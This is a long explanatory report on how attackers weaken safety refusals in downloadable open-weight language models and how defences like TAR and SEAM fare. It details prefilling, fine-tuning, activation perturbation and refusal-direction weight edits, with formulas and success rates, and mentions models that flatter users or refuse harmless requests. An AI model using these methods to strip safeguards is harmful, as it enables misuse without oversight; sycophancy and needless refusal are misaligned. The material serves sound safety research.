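# The open-weight attack surface: how attackers can combine, adapt and search for attacks on downloadable AI models

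## What downloading the weights lets an attacker do

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The trained weights are more or less the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). ChatGPT and Claude run on hosted models of this sort. Other developers release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

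People choose open-weight models because they cost less, because private data can stay on private machines, and because researchers can look inside them. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese-built and open-weight, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Open-weight models are also capable. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best one it had tested was four to seven months behind the leading hosted models on cybersecurity tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

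That makes it more important that their safeguards hold. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Publishing the weights removes some safeguards immediately, and people who download the weights can dismantle the rest.

### Where refusal comes from

When a user sends a request, the model converts it into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to transform them. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on what the user typed, while the weights stay the same from one request to the next. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a fragment of text), picks one, appends it and starts again. Someone with white-box access can read and alter both the weights and the activations, whereas the user of a hosted model sees little beyond the text it returns.

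A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from a huge body of text. The developer later teaches it to refuse by training it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers that mark the refusal as the better one. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) conclude in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of their own) are often just removing the refusals, not teaching the model anything harmful it didn't know. The attacker's job can therefore be much smaller than building a dangerous AI, unless the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data.

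### What stands around a hosted model

A hosted model has refusal training too, but its provider doesn't rely on that alone. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block those that look dangerous. Offline monitoring means reviewing past use for patterns of abuse.

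Providers can also act against particular people. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, companies that resell access have been able to label each request with the end customer behind it since October 2026, so that a ban can apply to only that customer. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. If these measures fail, the provider can patch the system or switch the model off.

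Safety training is the only one of these measures that sits in the weights, so it is the only one that comes with a download. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends this as protection against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, but acknowledges that users can trivially disable the filter. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorist use of technology, writes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware has no account, logging or content filter, and no provider can withdraw it.

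A fine-tuning API gives a customer more access than a chat window but less than downloaded weights. The provider trains a private copy of a hosted model on the customer's examples but keeps that copy on its own servers.

| Access | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change | How often the attacker can try | What the attacker can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The model's answers | The wording of the request, plus whatever options the provider offers | As often as price, rate limits and account bans allow, against a system that may change overnight | Little: the provider can log every request, though an attacker can disguise requests or spread them over accounts |
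| Fine-tuning API | Answers before and after training | The weights, indirectly, through examples the provider accepts | Once per paid training run, for as long as the provider sells them | Intent, if the harmful examples look harmless; the provider still holds the examples and the trained copy |
| Full weights | Every weight and every activation | Anything, including weights, activations, the opening words of an answer and any filter | As often as hardware and time allow, against a copy that never changes | Everything that happens on the attacker's own machine |

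### Combining, adapting and searching

Kuo and colleagues write that having the weights lets an attacker combine attacks, adapt them and search over them.

Combining means applying two or more attacks to the same model, together or in sequence. In Kuo and colleagues' example, the attacker first edits the weights to delete the internal signal associated with refusing, then writes the first words of the model's answer (prefilling). An attacker can't edit the weights of a hosted model, and can prefill its answers only if the provider allows it. Any attack on a hosted model also has to get past the provider's classifiers as well as the model's training. Providers layer imperfect defences in this way so that an attack that beats one still has to beat the next. After a download, only the model's training remains, and the attacker can combine several attacks against it.

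Adapting an attack means fitting it to a particular model. Someone who has the weights can measure how the model represents a harmful request internally and target that representation. Fitting helps even without internal measurements. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found that some reasoning models held up fairly well against generic prefills but gave way to ones tailored to the model. Hosted models have two safeguards against adapted attacks that downloaded models lack, which are secret weights and the provider's ability to patch. A carefully fitted attack on a hosted model can stop working the day the provider updates a classifier, whereas an attack fitted to a downloaded copy keeps working because the copy doesn't change.

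An attacker who has downloaded the weights can search for attacks by trying many variants and keeping whatever works. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of one weight edit on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and counted a request as broken if any version broke it. On a hosted model, a long run of refused requests from one customer gives the provider a reason to look at the account and perhaps close it. An attacker running the model on their own hardware avoids that monitoring, along with rate limits and bans.

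### A release nobody can take back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of why these models are hard to manage. Two of its reasons, already mentioned, are that users can disable external safeguards and tamper with the model itself. The others concern what happens to the weights after the developer releases them.

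In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was soon being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If someone had found a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can still slow the spread of a bad model by halting downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. Both steps help mostly with people who would not have misused the model anyway, because an attacker has every reason to keep the old file.

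Casper and colleagues also point out that no one can monitor the use of open-weight models from a central place. A hosted provider can check who its customers are and enforce its usage rules, but an open-weight model passes between many people, often across borders, and each of them may modify it and pass it on. This makes it easier for one participant to add something harmful and harder to establish afterwards who is responsible. Researchers also lack good figures on who uses a given model and for what, so even the size of the problem is difficult to estimate. Casper and colleagues do count thousands of openly published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

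### Where hosted models look less different

Kuo and colleagues write that attackers can combine, adapt and search for attacks on open-weight models in ways that are not possible against models behind an API. This claim is partly right and partly overstated.

Hosted models also have jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards around half the time. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, within three days of its launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the finding and barred foreign nationals from the model on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real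 time, so it suspended access for every user. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic says the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible. Hosted models remain open to attack, but this case shows that a provider can shut one off for everyone and restore it with a fix, which no publisher of weights can do.

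Attackers can also beat an open-weight model without using its weights. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models with prompts alone. Their multi-turn attacks succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, two to ten times the rate for single messages. Anyone can try the same kind of attack on a hosted model, but there they also have to get past filters.

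Fine-tuning doesn't divide cleanly between open-weight and hosted models, because a fine-tuning API lets a customer change a hosted model's weights. Tech Against Terrorism cites an older result in which ten adversarial examples and a few dollars of paid training removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model on its provider's own service. Several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite also used such APIs. But the provider decides how long to offer this access. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining ones on January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned copies also shut down with their base model, so a customer's modified GPT-4.1 is due to shut down with GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

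Anthropic has also restricted prefilling, which means writing the opening words of a model's answer. The company once recommended it to developers as a way to control the format of answers, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a request that includes a prefill can return an error. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can still prefill its answers.

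Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and no individual can run a model that size on hardware at home. Most people who want one will rent it from a hosting company, which can log and filter much as OpenAI can. Tech Against Terrorism calls this a logistics barrier and not a safety property. That seems right, because the barrier fails as soon as one company in a permissive jurisdiction serves a copy with its safeguards removed.

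Having the weights differs in kind from hosted access in two ways: the attacker can edit the model directly, and the publisher can never revoke access, as a hosted provider always can. A fine-tuning API changes weights by a method the provider chose, on examples it can inspect, and the provider keeps the result. The customer can't use it to read the activations and remove a chosen signal. Cost, detection and the number of tries differ only in degree. An attacker on a hosted model can pay for thousands of queries and spread them over false accounts, while one with the weights can do the same thing more cheaply and with less risk. Detection comes closest to being a difference in kind, because the developer has no chance of noticing an attack on private hardware. But hosted attackers already face varying chances of detection, of which zero is the extreme, and police can still catch someone by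 other means.

### Counting a success

Nearly all the evidence on these attacks is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge decides that the attack produced a harmful answer. The judge is usually another language model, because a single study can produce many thousands of answers. Kuo and colleagues gave their judge each request and response and had it answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the exchange was harmful.

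Struppek and colleagues built a stricter version. They used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 prefilling strategies with five variants each. Two judge models read every answer without seeing the prefill. One scored from 0 to 5 how far the answer would help someone do harm, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other gave a plain 0 or 1. They kept the lower of the two scores and counted a success at 0.8 or above. With $h(r,a,v)$ as that score for request $r$, strategy $a$ and variant $v$, and $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of requests, their most generous measure is

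$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{a,v}\, \mathbf{1}\left[h(r,a,v) \ge 0.8\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A request counts as broken if any of its 115 attempts worked. The researchers also put each request to the models 115 times with no prefill, and the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer at least once to 83% of the requests. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same attack budget, meaning the same number of tries.

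Judges can also misgrade answers. When Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 15% opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A scorer that looks for apologetic phrases would count these as refusals. A judge that reads the whole answer should catch them, but it can't test whether a described procedure works, so it may well rate a fluent, confident but wrong answer as harmful. Tech Against Terrorism would say that such an answer gives the attacker no uplift, its term for what a model adds beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources. A model can have an ASR close to 100% while giving bad advice, because ASR measures how often refusal failed.

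## Ways of changing a downloaded model

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can weaken its refusals by changing the start of its answer, the weights themselves, or its activations. These attacks fall into four families.

| Attack | What it changes | What the attacker needs | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The opening words of one answer | Control over the text the model continues from | Nothing; the weights stay the same |
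| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | Example answers and enough computing power to train | A changed model that anyone can copy |
| Perturbing activations | The intermediate results while the model runs | Software that can read and alter them | Nothing, once the attacker stops |
| Refusal-direction removal | The weights, through a direct edit | Sample requests, but no harmful answers | A changed model that anyone can copy |

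### Prefilling

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so it continues from an opening that an attacker wrote just as it would from its own. If that opening agrees to a harmful request, the most likely continuation is usually to comply.

Ordinary safety training leaves models badly exposed to this, for a reason that Qi, Panda and colleagues set out in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer made of tokens $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

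$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_2, h_3, \ldots \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can push this product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. In the extreme case, the first factor is 0 and the second is 1, so the model never starts the harmful answer itself but always completes it when someone supplies the first token.

Safety training may mostly change how a model begins its answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, opened with one of two stock phrases in response to 96.1% of harmful requests. Qi and colleagues compared its next-token probabilities along the text of harmful answers with those of the same model before safety training. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers had the model without safety training continue from a short refusal, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1%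 and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. This suggests that starting an answer with a few words of refusal can prevent most of the harmful answers that safety training would prevent.

Models end up this way because training gives them almost no examples of refusing after a harmful opening. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's own answers, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never corrects what follows one. With five prefilled tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful answer 42% of the time, and with forty it did so 57% of the time.

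Newer models have the same weakness. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published tests of 50 open-weight models from six providers, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7, gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next. They did not design their main strategies for any particular model. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for most of the other large recent models. Together, all 23 strategies succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model. The main exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, where the best single strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests and all of them together on 75%.

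The wording of the prefill made a big difference. Across six recent model set-ups, a generic promise to help worked on about 20% of requests, a promise that named the topic worked on 47%, and the three best strategies averaged between 67% and 74%. Model size mostly didn't matter.

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled that reasoning, most of these models put the harmful material there and then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted this as a successful attack, which seems right, since anyone running the model can read its reasoning. Prefilling the reasoning of the larger gpt-oss model worked on only 25% of requests. Attacks that skipped its reasoning succeeded on at least 99%, but they also lowered its score on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill tailored to the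 model worked on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points, and the researchers say it took little effort to write.

These figures are good evidence of whether the models refuse requests but weaker evidence of how dangerous they are, because most of the requests were for general information and needed little reasoning.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning attacks need few examples. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction, including many unlike the ten. Ten examples can't teach a model about that many subjects, so the training must have made it less likely to refuse.

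The 2024 work on the first few tokens helps explain the speed. Fine-tuning pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. A safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer and a much higher one to the rest, so the first training steps mostly change how answers begin. Qi and colleagues saw attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rise from 1.5% to 87.9% after six steps. When they repeated the attack with a training objective that penalised changes to the first five tokens, success reached only 4.6%, which is fairly direct evidence that the opening tokens matter. The penalty doesn't protect an open-weight model, because an attacker can leave it out.

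Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 100 harmless examples that contained no refusals. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They gave another copy extra safety training, which lowered its rate to 0%, but fine-tuning it on the same 100 examples then raised the rate to 85.7%.

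Attack success was still between 53% and 71% when Guo and colleagues picked the examples that pulled the weights least against the safety training. This suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a few of the 100 examples pulling in that direction. Other researchers attribute the loss of safety to the similarity between the new examples and the safety data, or to the model's tendency to revert towards its pretraining, which used far more text than the safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists both among the competing explanations.

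Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account. Write $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. For small changes, the damage to a safety behaviour is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly that behaviour reacts to a small change in each direction. Only a few directions matter much. A model has billions of weights, so a random change would almost entirely miss those few directions, and one might expect harmless training to be safe. Springer and colleagues accept that the first steps may well miss them. But the slope that training follows changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path towards the sensitive directions. Under their assumptions the drift grows at least with the square of training time $t$. Damage grows with the square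 of the drift, and so at least with $t^4$. If it grew exactly that fast, training for twice as long would do sixteen times the damage.

The result that Springer and colleagues call inevitable follows only if their conditions hold, including the bending. In practice the damage varies a lot. When Qi and colleagues trained on dialogue summaries in 2024, attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the rate for Google's Gemma barely changed. The method of training also matters. Guo and colleagues tried low-rank adaptation, a common method that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. After 100 examples attack success was 2.4%, lower than before training, though it reached 44.8% after 5,000. Training all the weights on 100 examples had also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,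 from 68.6% to 55.0%. That is a large drop, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. Some of the collapse in refusal probably reflects damage that training did to the whole model.

The study also translated the activations at each layer into the words they favoured. After the harmless training, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but a signal for complying appeared earlier and grew larger. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one recovered 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This recovery is less informative than it seems, because the last layer's activations almost entirely determine the next word.

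### Changing activations and deleting the refusal direction

The activations at one point in a model are a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that directions in this space often correspond to particular concepts or behaviours. To find one that corresponds to refusing, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations separately over harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the two averages.

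Two dimensions are enough to show what they did with it. Let $h$ be an activation and $r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far $h$ points along $r$. Subtracting that much of $r$ leaves an activation with no refusal component:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Take $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. Then $h \cdot r = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so

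$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The new activation has a dot product of 0 with $r$. An activation that already had no component along $r$, such as $(1.6, -1.2)$, stays unchanged. This is roughly why the operation can stop refusals without destroying the model's other abilities.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Subtracting the direction while the models ran made all of them refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model declined to answer, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

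Subtracting the refusal direction at run time is a perturbation of activations, and the attacker has to repeat it every time the model runs. Refusal-direction removal makes the change permanent by editing the weights. If a weight matrix $W$ turns an input $z$ into an output $Wz$, the attacker can replace $W$ with $W - r r^{\top} W$, so that the output never has a component along the refusal direction $r$. Arditi and colleagues show that editing every matrix that feeds the model's running activations in this way is equivalent to subtracting the direction at run time. Perturbing activations is more flexible, because the attacker can vary the strength of the perturbation, apply it to a single request, or use a direction other than the refusal direction. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automated optimisation to find perturbations that draw out unwanted behaviour,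 so that they could train models against them.

The weight edit cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model and did little damage. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell somewhat more. The edited 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.4% of requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 62.9% without it. Anyone running the model can leave the system prompt out.

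This kind of editing also works on recent models. Struppek and colleagues tried each request five times on edited models and got harmful answers to 98.3% of requests from gpt-oss-120b, 91.6% from the standard Qwen3-Next and 78.2% from its reasoning version. They also had another model compare these answers with those that prefilling got from the unedited models. It chose the prefilled answers in 87% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited models' answers in at least 86% of cases for both versions of Qwen3-Next, so neither attack is better in general.

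### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Arditi and colleagues said they didn't know what their direction meant, and that it might have stood for refusal, harm or danger. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal are distinct inside a model. They looked at activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the first position, requests grouped by whether they were harmful, even if the model went on to answer them. At the second, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

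In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals differ by adding a question to harmless requests, asking the model whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no. A reader of the online post about the paper objected that answering "no" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by bringing out refusal words. That weakens the claim that the direction represents a decision to refuse, but not the claim that it differs from harmfulness.

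*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation between harm and refusal signals in five model families. This separation explains how some jailbreaks work. A prompt that gave the model a persona left the harm signal strong but suppressed the refusal signal. Rewording a request to sound innocent suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both. The harm signal came back once the model was writing a harmful answer, though more weakly when the request was disguised as code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the model's recognition of harm grows stronger further into a harmful answer, but shows up clearly only when researchers insert one of the formatting tokens that normally introduce the model's turn.

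Refusal also involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control it, with up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime and declining because a question is incomplete. Each kind had its own direction, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding any of these directions changed the model in almost the same way, making it refuse more of everything. Removing the safety direction ended most safety refusals, but models still declined 30% to 50% of the requests they had other reasons to refuse.

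So the single-direction account accurately describes what an attacker can do, though not how models represent refusal. An attacker only wants to get rid of safety refusals, and targeting one direction is usually enough to do that.

### Is refusal a thin layer?

All four families of attack suggest that refusal is a thin layer that training adds late, over knowledge that stays in the model. If so, removing and restoring refusal should both take little compute, and the model should still be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones after an attack. The experiments above support the first two predictions. On the third, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions hardly changed how the model internally distinguished them from harmless ones.

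However, some evidence suggests that removing the refusal direction also blurs the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Kuo and colleagues removed it from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and plotted the model's activations before and after it wrote an answer. Harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones at first, but those that the model answered moved closer to the harmless group. This evidence comes from a small model and a plot that reduces thousands of dimensions to two.

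Developers could make refusal thicker than most of them do. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, and the success rate of prefilling fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that made prefilling less effective and suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

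Even when a model's refusal extends beyond the first few words of an answer, fine-tuning can still remove it easily. The model that Qi and colleagues made resistant to prefilling remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. Refusal can be "thin" because it covers only the first few words, because it depends on few directions in the activations, or because a small change to the weights removes it, and progress on the first of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the other two.

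A model that kept its dangerous knowledge and still refused after long attempts with all four kinds of attack would be strong evidence against the explanation. Some developers have tried to train such safeguards. It would also be strong evidence against the explanation if models routinely lost the relevant knowledge along with their refusals and gave fluent but wrong answers. Attack success rates can't show this loss. General tests such as MMLU suggest that knowledge mostly survives the direct weight edit, but they contain few of the questions an attacker would care about.

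### Bringing out knowledge and adding it

Adding knowledge that a model lacks can be far harder for an attacker than eliciting knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas removing refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat had taken six steps. The two experiments used different models and measured different things, so the ratio of step counts means little, but a gap that large is what one would expect if adding knowledge takes much more training than removing refusal.

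The result has limits. The models were small, and the researchers measured biological knowledge with questions that stand in for dangerous information without containing it. The filtered models could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so an attacker can add knowledge by giving the model documents, without changing the weights. The attacker still has to find the right documents, which may be the hardest part for a novice.

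Whether an attacker needs to add anything to the model depends on the harm. Removing refusal is enough for harassment, propaganda and fraudulent messages, because they require little beyond the ability to write well, and a developer can't filter that ability out of a useful model. Much the same is true of simple malicious code, since a model that can write ordinary programs already has most of the skill. Removing refusal is probably also enough for the general questions about weapons that Struppek and colleagues asked, as long as the developer didn't filter the training text.

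If information was never in the training text, the attacker has to train the model on it or supply it in the prompt. Such information includes topics the developer filtered out, discoveries made after training ended, and practical know-how that nobody has written down. For difficult technical work, a model may have been trained on all the relevant papers and still be unable to plan the work or spot its own mistakes. None of the four attacks improves these abilities unless the attacker also trains the model on the task. Struppek and colleagues didn't test requests for help with such work, so their near-perfect success rates don't measure how much help an attacker would get.

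## Safeguards built to survive modification

A developer who expects attackers to modify a model can try to make its refusals hard to remove, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of it by filtering the training data. Durable refusals would cover every kind of harmful request, but they leave the knowledge in the weights for anyone who gets past them. Filtering covers only the topics the developer filters, but an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere.

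### TAR: training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. At each step of TAR, the training program fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked copy safer. The method looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

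$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, $a$ is one attack from that set, and $a(\theta)$ is the weights after the attack. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks. $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were before TAR. The two $\lambda$s set how much each goal counts.

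An exact adjustment would require tracing how every original weight influenced every step of the simulated attack, which takes too much computation. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift $\delta$, so that $a(\theta) = \theta + \delta$. A small change to $\theta$ then changes the attacked copy by the same amount, so the program can apply the slope it measures there directly to the original.

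The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error on text about weapons, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the simulated attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, meaning probability spread over many possible next tokens, eventually blocked the attacker for the whole run. To protect refusals, they used a loss that favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

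In 2024 they reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 26 attacks. It has done worse in other researchers' tests. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their 2025 comparison because earlier tests had found that it struggled against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and general ability. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained protected 8-billion-parameter Llama models on dual-use biology, varying only how far each training step moved the weights. At four of five settings, the TAR model scored above 60% on a test of that knowledge within about 130 steps. None of the ten earlier defences they tried held up across the settings.

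### SEAM: making the attack backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach. Their method, SEAM, lets the attacker fine-tune but tries to ensure that doing so ruins the model. It minimises

$$L_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta\,\cos\big(g_a(\theta),\, g_b(\theta)\big)$$

The last term contains the new idea. $g_a$ is the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, which is the direction in weight space that increases this error fastest, and $g_b$ is the same thing for harmless answers. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers moves the weights by a small step $-\eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The error on harmless answers then changes by roughly

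$$-\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\,\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a gradient. If the cosine is negative, this quantity is positive, so every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

$L_{\text{ul}}$ is low when the model is bad at predicting harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more. $L_{\text{up}}$ is the model's error on refusals to the same harmful requests. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms. All three terms seem to be needed. Without the cosine term, attacks left the model's general ability mostly intact, and without $L_{\text{up}}$, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.

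On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. After the strongest fine-tuning attack, the average fell below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. An attacker could try to preserve the model's abilities by mixing harmless examples into the attack. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures with up to 20% harmful examples. The harmfulness score (a classifier's average rating of the answers) reached 76.6% for the ordinary model and 9.5% for the SEAM model, which also kept its general ability.

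SEAM's developers counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10% while its general score stayed above 30%, and reported that none of their main attacks achieved this. But when they fine-tuned on categories of harm that SEAM hadn't trained against, the weakest attack scored 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7% for general ability, which narrowly meets their criterion. They did not test attacks designed to learn one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, which they left for future work. An attacker whose copy self-destructs also loses little beyond computing time, because they can start again from the original file.

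### When the attacker doesn't fine-tune

TAR and SEAM were both designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly excluded jailbreaks from the attacks they considered, and Wang and colleagues defined the attack as training on harmful examples. Refusal-direction removal and prefilling involve no training, so neither defense's objective directly prevents them.

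Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and of smaller Qwen and Gemma models. They then attacked them with direction removal and with prefilling, using one generic opening for every request. The requests came from three public collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. The judge was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model made for HarmBench. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rates in percent were:

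| Benchmark | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | Ordinary refusal training | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
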